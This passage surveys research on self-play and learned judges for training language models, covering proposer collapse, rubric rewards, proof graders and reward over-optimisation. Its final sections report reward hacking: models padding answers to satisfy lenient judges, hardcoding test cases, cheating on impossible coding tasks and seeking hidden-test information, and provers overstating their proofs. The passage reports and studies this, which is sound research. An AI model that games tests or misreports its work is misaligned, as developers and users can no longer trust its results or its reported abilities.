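In practice, a proposer and a solver stop improving each other, although in principle they could continue forever. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the proposer's reward, which in most of these methods depends only on how often the solver succeeds. In a form of reward hacking called proposer collapse, the proposer learns over a long run to write problems that have the right success rate but don't help the solver improve.

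They observed this in Lean, where their proposer drifted towards theorems with long conclusions that joined many claims with "or". Proving "A or B or C" only requires proving one of the three, so extra claims can make a theorem more confusing without making it more instructive. By the end, over 80% of the proposed theorems had this form, compared with less than 10% of the human problems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long.

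To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the guide. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek had already trained on Lean. The researchers fixed a set of 3,323 target theorems, mostly translations of human-written problems. Each round of training then works as follows:

1. For every target that is still unsolved, the proposer writes a related but simpler theorem.
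2. The solver attempts each target and each new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide scores each new theorem for its relevance to the target and the clarity of its statement.
4. The solver learns from its correct proofs, and the proposer learns from a reward that multiplies difficulty by the guide's score.

Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in 2 of its 8 attempts and the guide gives it 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proposer's reward is

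(1 − 2/8) × 0.8 = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6

before the training program rescales the rewards of the whole batch to run from 0 to 1. A convoluted theorem with the same success rate but a guide score of 0.1 would get only 0.075. If the solver never succeeds, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch, the difficulty part is zero. (In the experiments, the guide's scores actually ran from 0 to 8, but the rescaling cancels the difference.)

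With the guide, the proposed theorems stayed about as short and simple as the targets. A curve fitted to the results predicts that the solver would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets, 7% more than with the best ordinary RL method. The solver also made steady progress on the 1,346 targets that ordinary RL never solved, and solved almost 10% of them.

The guide affected the solver's results less than it affected how the theorems looked. Without it, the predicted ceiling was 65.5%, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Tying each new theorem to a target mattered more. With neither a target nor a guide, the proposer wrote many difficult theorems, but the solver did no better on the targets than with ordinary RL. The researchers also tried a fixed proposer, which did not learn, like the one AlphaProof uses when it trains on variants of a hard problem.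 This worked better than ordinary RL, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the fixed proposer wrote.

After 6.3 million generated outputs, the 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover solved in four attempts at each (its pass@4 score). The comparison favors the small model, which had trained on these problems and generated about 1,900 outputs per target, while the large model had no practice on them. The small model's score also counts every target it had solved at any point. The result still shows that a long period of self-play can substitute for a much larger model on a fixed set of problems.

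A solver can also cause the proposer to stop learning. With CISPO, an RL method related to GRPO, the solver's answers quickly lost their variety. It then solved most problems either every time or never, so the proposer earned no reward. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on problems it solved at most half the time.

### What enters the training set

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that researchers pay too much attention to rewards and too little to which problems the solver practises on. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs it wrote itself. In some runs, a gate admitted a program to the training set only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice, while in others the gate was off.

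They also varied the rewards. The solver's reward depended either on the output that Python computed or on how many of its 16 answers agreed with each other. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver matched either Python's output or the output that the proposer itself had claimed. Before training, the model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly. Afterwards, the results were as follows:

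| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | With gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Python | 71% | 0.2% |
| Python | agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
| its own claims | agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| its own claims | Python | – | 0.6% |

Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement can give the same wrong answer 16 times and receive full reward. All its answers then score the same, so the reward provides no signal for changing the solver. Using Python in the proposer's reward made this collapse happen faster, perhaps because the proposer then wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's answers to agree.

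More surprisingly, checking answers with Python didn't help. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output changed from run to run or depended on how Python displays a number, so even a correct prediction might earn no reward. Pu and colleagues confirmed this with a tiny programming language in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. Without the gate, a solver with an exact reward stayed near its starting level in this language, while solvers that learned from agreement still collapsed.

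The gate had to be strict. When it let through 20% of the invalid programs, the model still predicted 65% of outputs correctly, but when it let through 40%, accuracy fell to 0.4%. Letting through 5% made almost no difference when the researchers did so from the start of training, but it did harm when they began partway through. These results are hard to reconcile, so the exact thresholds may vary from run to run.

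Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward, but their gate is an exact check that uses Python, so even the model that learned only from agreement depended on something outside itself. The gate also tests only whether a problem is valid, and self-play needs protection from pointless problems as well as broken ones. A gate like this would have let through the sprawling theorems in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, which were valid Lean, and many of which were provable.

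The gate couldn't maintain the supply of new problems either. Learning was fast for about 160 steps, then slowed as the solver went back over old problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed programs entered the training set, mostly because the others were too easy or too hard. The researchers suggest occasionally adding outside problems.

### SPADE: writing whole environments

Many practical tasks take a series of actions, unlike a Python exercise, which ends after one answer. Training a model for such tasks requires environments, and *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that major AI companies have considered spending over $1 billion a year on them. In SPADE, the model writes the environments itself. Each is a complete Python program that sets up a situation, responds to each action and decides the reward. A guessing game, for example, would choose a secret word,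 mark the correct letters in each guess and end after six tries.

The proposer also writes a hint for each environment, and the solver tries the environment with and without it. The proposer's reward is the solver's score with the hint minus its score without it, so scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.6. The proposer gets no reward for an environment that is impossible even with the hint, or for one so easy that the solver doesn't need it.

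The proposer draws on documents from a large pretraining corpus and on a memory of earlier environments, both of which Liu and colleagues found to be critical. A model that plays only against itself has the same knowledge as proposer and as solver, and it may reinforce its own mistakes. The documents add subjects and facts that the model wouldn't have generated. AlphaZero's two sides also had the same knowledge, but in Go the rules and the search kept producing unforeseen positions.

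With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best fixed-environment method on eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. It also raised scores on two tests of software tool use by 5.7 and 13.9 points. SPADE therefore goes beyond exercises with a single answer, but its reward is somewhat less certain. Although Python runs the environment exactly as written, the model wrote the code that decides what counts as success.

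The hint reward can also be high for an environment that teaches nothing. Suppose an environment gives the solver one guess at a random number between 1 and 10, and the hint reveals the number. The solver succeeds every time with the hint and a tenth of the time without it, so the proposer gets a reward of 0.9. Liu and colleagues' training recipe includes measures against reward hacking, but the reward formula alone doesn't exclude this case.

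### Starting from random weights

All these methods begin with a pretrained model. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried to replace pretraining itself. They started two small networks, a generator and a learner, from random weights, as AlphaZero did. The generator writes short programs in a minimal language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. Running a program produces a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the learner practises predicting the next byte.

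The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict, but random bytes are always hard to predict and contain nothing to learn. They chose this reward instead:

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|

Here θ_now is the learner's current parameters and θ_past is their values halfway back through training, so the difference summarises what the learner has recently learned. The gradient, ∇L(y), describes how training on the new sequence *y* would change the parameters, and P scales each parameter as the training program does. The product is large if training on *y* would add more of the same kind of learning. It is small for a mastered sequence, which has almost no gradient, and for random bytes, which would change the parameters in unrelated directions.

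Within 512 rounds, the generator found programs that produce recognisable mathematical sequences, including a Fibonacci sequence. None of 164 million randomly drawn programs produced a Fibonacci sequence. The learner could also reverse a string of bytes or add two numbers from examples in its input, without further training.

Cowsik and colleagues measured how well the learner predicted web text, images, music, speech, computer code and DNA, none of which it had trained on. They fitted the results with

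L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the average number of bits the learner needs per byte, C is the amount of computation and E is the level that the curve approaches. A and α are constants fitted to each type of data. For web text α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to E. Earlier studies that trained on text directly had found values between 0.048 and 0.099.

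The researchers still used natural data for tuning. They chose the learning rates, the batch size and the strength of a penalty in the generator's training by how well the learner predicted web text and human DNA, and they acknowledge this as limited leakage. "Zero data" therefore means that no natural data directly changed the networks' parameters. The tuning didn't use images or music, so it probably doesn't explain all of the learner's progress on those.

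The scaling result shows that practice on self-generated programs can make a network steadily better at predicting real-world data. Choosing programs at random worked much less well, so the generator's learning mattered. But a similar value of α means only that the learner approaches its own limit at a similar rate, and that limit may be far worse than that of a model trained on text. In one comparison, a learner with a million parameters needed 5.34 bits per byte of web text. That is better than the 8 bits needed when guessing blindly among all 256 byte values, but worse than the fewer than 5 needed when using only how often each character occurs in English.

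All the networks in the study had fewer than 25 million parameters, about a seven-thousandth as many as GPT-3, so the trend may not continue at useful sizes. Cowsik and colleagues also stress that a program can discover the Fibonacci sequence without human help but has to get facts about a particular world, such as the capital of France, from that world. They present the method as a possible addition to ordinary pretraining. In one test, starting from the self-play network reduced the image data needed for training from 588 million tokens to 421 million, though this comparison excludes the computation used for self-play. Most of the advantage in accuracy had disappeared by the end of training.

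### What replaces the rules of Go

AlphaZero could practise alone because the rules of its game guaranteed several things at once. Language models recover them separately and to different degrees:

| AlphaZero's guarantee | How far language models recover it | Outside anchor |
|---|---|---|
| An exact result | Fully in simple games and Lean, and in Python if the output is unambiguous | Game rules, Lean, Python |
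| Only valid positions | Yes, with a strict gate | Lean, Python |
| An opponent of equal strength | Yes in two-player games, only roughly with a proposer | Game rules, or a success rate measured with an exact check |
| Endless new practice | For a time | Target problems, documents |
| Practice at the task that matters | Only near the chosen targets | Human problems, documents, a guide |

The last guarantee took no effort in Go, so it is easy to overlook, but neither Lean nor Python can check whether a proposer's problems are worth solving. To get useful problems, Bailey and colleagues relied on target problems people had written and on a guide whose instructions they had refined by reading its results. They suggest that the guide will eventually have to learn which problems are useful, for example from whether the solver goes on to prove the targets, but they haven't tested this.

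## Learned judges and rubrics in place of a win condition

Lean and Python can't grade a short story, an article summary or advice about a sore knee. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which such open-ended writing makes up 56.4% of language model use. To train models on it, developers replace the win condition with a learned judge, a model that scores answers where no exact check exists.

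### Karpathy's comparison

In August 2024, Karpathy compared AlphaGo's training with the usual way of training language models on human preferences. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back* reports that he imagined DeepMind showing people about 100,000 pairs of Go positions and asking which they liked better. A reward model would learn to imitate their preferences, and AlphaGo would then practise reaching positions that the model scored highly, whether or not they led to a win. Karpathy called such a reward model a "vibe check".

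A reward model of this kind, also called a preference model, gives each answer a score r. Training assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. Only the difference between two scores matters, so no score means "solved" the way +1 means "won" in Go.

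The formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. Suppose people compare two answers about whether two medicines are safe to take together. One is short and correct, and the other is long, confident and wrong. If the raters don't know the pharmacology, many will choose the second, and the network will learn to score length and confidence highly. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Rubrics as Rewards* that preference models tend to pick up on length, formatting and raters' biases.

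If AlphaGo had been trained on strong players' ratings of board positions, it would probably have improved at first, because their preferences would have been closely related to winning. Karpathy adds that such training can't run for long, because the model soon learns to exploit the reward model. His comparison is least fair to preference models on tasks such as writing a joke or a polite email, where pleasing the reader is much of the task. He asks how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article, and the newer methods are attempts to get closer to one.

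### Judges that reason before they score

A preference model outputs a number without reasons. Many newer judges are language models that write an assessment before scoring an answer or choosing between two. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), for example, describes a judge for stories that writes out its reasoning, on the grounds that a bare score gives RL too little guidance.

A judge can make the right choice for a bad reason. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a way to check the reasons. One model reads the task and both answers, then lists one to five points that a good comparison should address. A second model, which is not given the judge's final choice, checks how the judge's critique deals with each point. The judge then uses this feedback to revise its critique and its choice.

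Model judges are also sensitive to the order and appearance of the answers they compare, according to *Reward Engine* (2026). The paper's method treats the reward like software. Before training, it tests the reward on counterexamples, and any repair must still handle all the earlier cases. The reward then stays fixed while the model learns from it.

### Rubrics written for each task

Another way to make a judge more reliable is to ask it narrower questions. A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight w_j. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion (c_j = 1) or doesn't (c_j = 0), and the reward is

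r = Σ_j w_j · c_j / Σ_j w_j

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 3 for the right dose and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and third criteria gets

(5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 7/10 = 0.7

GRPO can then compare this reward with the rewards for other answers to the same question. But the answer earned 0.7 despite giving a wrong dose, which could be dangerous. The weights reflect someone's opinion of what matters, and a poor choice can give a harmful answer a high reward. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches a key, the formula reduces to RL with verifiable rewards.

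Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, using about 20,000 questions in medicine and about as many in science. Each question came with a reference answer, which OpenAI models used to write a rubric for that question. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. Qwen then wrote 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In one version, GPT-4o-mini checked each criterion and a program added up the points. In the other, which worked better overall, it read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

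The researchers tested the medical model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than training on GPT-4o-mini's score without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7%. (Both figures are relative, not percentage points.)

A smaller experiment compared several sources of reward. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 of the HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

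| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone and a reference answer alone each added about 8 points to the judge's plain score, and together they added 12. A reference answer gives the judge outside knowledge, while a rubric alone mostly gets it to apply what it already knows more carefully. Even when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the trained model scored 31.9%. The exact weights of the rubric criteria seemed to matter little. In a related test, the score was 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% without the labels that marked some criteria as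 more important than others.

GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training reward and the HealthBench scores, and no person graded the answers in these experiments. A model that had only learned to produce answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would therefore also have done well on HealthBench. The GPQA result is better evidence because that test has an answer key, but the gain was much smaller.

Rubrics can also contain mistakes. A sample question in the science set asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The model-written rubric repeats the error and assigns 4 points to explaining how immulcifiers work. An answer that pointed out the error could lose those points.

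Rubrics are useful even where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that an answer check would miss. Such a rubric could mark down the false doubling rule for regions in a circle.

### Models that grade themselves

If judging only requires applying existing knowledge, the judge may not have to be a stronger model than the one it trains. Moonshot AI used self-grading to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters released in 2025. For tasks such as creative writing, the model writes several answers, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics describe the general values Moonshot wants the model to have, and others are meant to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of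 instruction.

K2 first learned to judge answers from preference data. During RL, Moonshot kept training the critic on problems with checkable answers, so that its judgement would improve along with K2's answers. The company expected this to make its judgements on subjective tasks more reliable too. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, based on more than 3,000 votes from users who compared two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. This ranking reflects all of K2's training, so it doesn't show how much self-grading contributed.

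Motwani and colleagues isolated the effect of self-grading in a much smaller model. They first defined the generation-verification gap, the gap between checking and producing:

gap = V(N) − G

G is the average quality of a single answer from the model. V(N) is the average quality of the answer it picks as the best of N attempts. A positive gap, V(N) − G, means the model can pick out better answers than it usually produces.

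To measure the gap, they had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters write several stories for each prompt, compare them in pairs and pick the best. GPT-5.2 then compared the selected stories with ordinary ones and picked the selected story more than half the time, even when the smaller model had chosen from only two. This win rate rose with the number of stories to choose from and was higher for the 8-billion-parameter model. Since GPT-5.2's choices were the measure of quality, the experiment shows that the smaller models' choices partly match GPT-5.2's.

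They then used this ability as a reward for the 4-billion-parameter model. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in each group two at a time, on one criterion. A story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so in a group of eight, a story that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or 0.71. Every 100 training steps, the researchers add another criterion. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria, each of the four earlier ones gets 0.125.

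Adding criteria gradually gives the model less time to exploit any one of them. Models trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, kept improving on it, but their overall story quality peaked at around step 100. Gains levelled off within a few hundred steps with a fixed rubric but continued for more than 1,000 steps with changing criteria.

Three professional annotators judged the final stories. Each compared 500 pairs, with one story from the trained model and one from the original, in random order. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons. Model judges were less consistent. On a separate writing test, the trained model won 69% of comparisons according to GPT-5.2 but only 59% according to Claude Opus 4.5. Claude also gave the trained model a slightly lower rubric score than the original, 40.0 against 40.8.

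The same method raised HealthBench scores by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% for training with HealthBench's own rubric for each conversation and 8.3% for an ordinary fixed rubric. This is weaker evidence than the result on stories, because a model did the grading and the training criteria were much the same as the test's. The researchers had derived their 13 criteria from HealthBench's rubrics.

### A grader for proofs

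In mathematics, the gap between checking and producing was missing at first. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained to get right final answers often called a proof valid even when it had obvious flaws. DeepSeek therefore trained a grader before it trained a prover. The procedure partly answers a question that the gold-medal results of 2025 left open, since it shows one way to reward proofs in ordinary language without Lean:

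1. The company collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the attempts: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
2. A grader learned through RL to list a proof's faults and predict the experts' score s. If it predicted s′, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.
3. Experts then scored the grader's reports, and a second grader learned to predict those scores.
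4. DeepSeek continued training the first grader, now multiplying its reward by the second grader's score for the report.
5. A prover learned to write proofs, with the first grader's score as its reward.

The second grader closes a loophole in step 2. Without it, a grader could earn full reward on a proof that deserves 0 by predicting 0 and inventing a fault. With the second grader's feedback, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second grader also measured this improvement, so the increase isn't independent evidence.

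DeepSeek also wanted the prover to judge its own work. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, the prover tended to claim success even where the grader easily found flaws. The company changed the reward to

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gives its own proof, and m is the quality of its self-assessment. A correct proof with an accurate, well-argued self-assessment earns 1. A prover whose proof is fatally flawed still earns 0.24 if it explains the flaw well, but earns nothing if it rates the proof perfect. The prover can therefore earn more by finding its own mistakes, and more still by fixing them before it submits the proof.

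As the prover improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find, so the grader has to improve too. DeepSeek has the grader analyse each new proof many times, and a second grader checks the faults it reports. If enough analyses with confirmed faults agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the proof's label. If no analysis has a confirmed fault, the label is 1. The company discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. The grader then trains on these labels. This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

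DeepSeek's procedure labels a proof using many analyses, which together are more reliable than one, and trains the grader to reach the same verdict in a single analysis. For a judge, this is the closest equivalent to AlphaGo Zero's improvement step. But AlphaGo Zero also learned from the final result of each game, and the grader has no such result to learn from. If all the analyses miss the same fault, the procedure labels the proof as correct, and the grader learns to overlook such faults.

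Human experts graded the main results, although DeepSeek chose the experts. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It used a great deal of computation on each problem, starting with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revising the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The problems were public before DeepSeek released the model, so some may have been in its training data. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but only DeepSeek's own grader judged those proofs. This comparison favours DeepSeek because its model, unlike the other two, was trained to meet that grader's standards.

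### How a judge can teach a model better than itself

The case for learned judges is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. You can check a sudoku solution much faster than you can find it, and many people who couldn't write a good novel can recognise one. A judge only has to recognise a better answer when the model happens to produce one, and training then makes such answers more common.

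Suppose a model writes sound proofs 20% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of sound proofs but also 10% of flawed ones. Out of every 100 proofs, the judge would accept 18 sound ones and 8 flawed ones, so 69% of the accepted proofs would be sound. If the model learned to write only proofs like the accepted ones, its success rate would rise to 69%. If the judge instead accepted 60% of flawed proofs, the success rate would rise to only 27%.

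A second round might add nothing. If the judge always makes the same mistakes, it will now accept every proof the model writes, including the 31% that are flawed. Further progress requires a judge that is better at finding the remaining flaws. Both successful methods address this. Motwani and colleagues change the criteria, and DeepSeek retrains the grader.

The experiments support the claim that a model can outperform the judge that trains it. In the story experiment, the judge was a copy of the original model, and professional readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's. But the trained model was still weak. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it won only 40% of comparisons with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model and 28% with the 14-billion-parameter one. Self-grading recovered part of a larger model's advantage, which is far short of exceeding human writers.

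### Does the human ceiling return?

Silver and Sutton objected that human raters can reward only what they recognise as good. A learned judge seems to have the same limit, because its standards come from human text, human preferences or rubrics that people approved. One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical set is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The rubric awards 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, because that is the amount in the reference answer. If doctors later discovered that a different amount was better, a model that had already recommended it would have lost those points.

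*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) uses human writing as the target, learning rubrics from the difference between expert writing and a model's writing. One model writes criteria that score the experts' text as far above the writing model's text as possible, and the writing model then trains to meet them. This repeats until the judge can no longer distinguish the model's text from the experts'. The paper reports large gains on sections of academic papers, continuations of prize-winning fiction and sections of Wikipedia articles. But this source of reward runs out as the writing model approaches the experts' level. The judge was also far larger than the writing model, with 2.4 trillion parameters compared with 27 billion, so these gains don't show that a model can teach itself.

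It matters less that a judge's knowledge came from people if its standards are enough to settle the question. People decided what counts as a valid proof, but a judge that applies those rules can recognise a valid proof nobody has found before, because everything it needs is on the page. By contrast, experts couldn't see the value of Move 37 from the board alone. A new treatment is more like Move 37. Medical knowledge can rule out many bad ideas, but whether the treatment works depends on facts about the body that may not be in any judge's training data.

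DeepSeekMath-V2's Putnam score shows that a judge with human standards doesn't restrict a model to the level of the best human contestants. But its graders learned from scores that experts had given, and experts could follow its proofs well enough to mark them. None of the experiments produced work whose quality people couldn't recognise, so they don't test the ceiling where it matters most. People may not be a reliable check there either. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that when tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, human evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors.

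### Where checking is no easier

Some judgements require the same knowledge as the work itself. To check a historical date without looking it up, a judge has to know the date, and a model that believes the wrong one will probably approve it in its own answer. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. They found that models improved most where the checks were strongest. Proof checkers ranked highest, and a model's opinion of its own work ranked lowest. *Reward Engine* also notes that merely prompting a model again can account for gains that researchers credited to self-critique.

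In translation, some qualities are easier to check than others. Chen and colleagues describe a study that tested nine language models on literary translation in seven language pairs. When the models revised their drafts, fluency, style and terminology improved, but faithfulness to the original improved less and not as consistently. A judge can detect an awkward sentence from the translation alone, but detecting a wrong meaning requires understanding the original at least as well as the translator did.

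Creative writing is easy to check in the sense that any reader can say which story she prefers, but readers differ. Motwani and colleagues cite a study in which expert judges of creative writing reached an agreement of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging many opinions gives a steadier reward, but it favours stories that most readers like over those that a few readers would love.

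Checking also loses its advantage when success depends on future events. A judge can check that a business plan is clear and its sums add up, but to know whether the business will succeed, it would need to predict customers and competitors about as well as a good founder. That information has to come from trying the plan rather than from a better rubric, which is why Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards.

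Developers already use rubric rewards to train models for research planning, and a judge can assess whether a proposed experiment is well designed. Chen and colleagues separate this from choosing what deserves evaluation in the first place, a problem that a better judge of finished work doesn't solve. For example, a model could earn full marks for a careful plan to answer a question that isn't worth answering.

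## How models exploit an imperfect reward

More training to win at Go made AlphaZero play better, because winning was exactly what its designers wanted. A judge's score or a set of tests only approximates what developers want from a language model, so the model can raise its score while its work gets worse. This is reward hacking, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The self-play analogy can hold outside games and proofs only if a model can train extensively on an imperfect reward before further training makes its work worse.

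### The over-optimisation law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the problem at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people score answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then trained a language model to maximize the score from a small reward model, and scored its answers with the large one, treating that score as the true reward.

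The small model's score kept rising. The true reward rose at first and then fell, following the formula

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the gain in true reward since the start of training, and d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The divergence compares each answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under the starting model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the trained model's answers. The constant α describes how fast the true reward improves at first, and β describes how strongly the small model's faults reduce the true reward as training goes on.

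With α = 1, β = 0.5 and natural logarithms, for example, the gain is 1.00 at d = 1. It peaks where log d = 1, at d = 2.72, with a value of 2.72 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.36. It falls to 0.98 by d = 5 and reaches zero at d = 7.4, where log d = 2. Training beyond that point leaves the model worse than it was at the start, though its measured score may be the highest yet.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and at a higher value. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The true reward peaked at nearly the same distance for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

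Gao and colleagues distinguish random errors in a reward model from errors on unfamiliar answers. Random errors only slow the rise in true reward, because some of the training goes toward answers that scored too high by chance. They think the true reward eventually falls mainly because of answers unlike any the reward model has seen. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it will favour length, and the language model will keep adding text after it stops helping readers.

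The rise and fall is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount, which does no harm because the ranking stays correct. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the reward's accuracy among the best answers matters most. Correcting a known bias may not be enough, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and that correcting for length did not remove the decline.

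### Judges that accept too much

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to reward their medical model and to grade it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two roles in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini, then had three stronger models from different companies apply the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. In medicine, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. The medical model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

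GPT-4o-mini often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. For example, if a rubric requires both the dose of paracetamol and the daily maximum, the judge may accept the dose alone. GPT-4o-mini also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, and for answers that were on the right topic but said something different from the criterion.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence in an 8-billion-parameter model. On difficult medical questions, the score given by GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%, while the score given by a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. By then the answers consisted largely of headings and placeholder lists, which can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" without much content. Because one judge's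 score fell while the other's rose, a fixed difference in generosity can't fully explain the gap between them.

To study how models start exploiting a reward, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased the judge's score by adding a bonus whenever an answer used certain words, followed a certain format, offered a blessing or praised itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. After a slow start, it usually spread within about 100 steps. One model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench after training, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

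A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with a much more accurate judge. The three strongest models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on their being correct or leaving something out. It is harder to write a rubric that covers errors than one that covers required content, because nobody can list every way an answer could be wrong.

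### Programs that pass the tests without solving the task

Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the reward depends on three test lists. A program that stores the three sorted lists and returns the matching one passes every test but can't sort anything else. RL would reinforce it just as much as a real solution.

Developers measure this tendency with impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of a system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), gives Anthropic's figures for impossible coding problems. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of them, or 37.5% when the instructions discouraged it. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 37.5% and 20.0%. Opus 4.7 cheated on 45% by default and 12.5% with such an instruction, according to All Things How, a technology site. Most real tasks have an honest solution,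 so these rates probably overstate how often the models cheat in ordinary use. The rates also come from finished models, so they don't measure how often cheating earned a reward in training.

Cheating also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating, including attempts to obtain information about hidden tests, than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence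 interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

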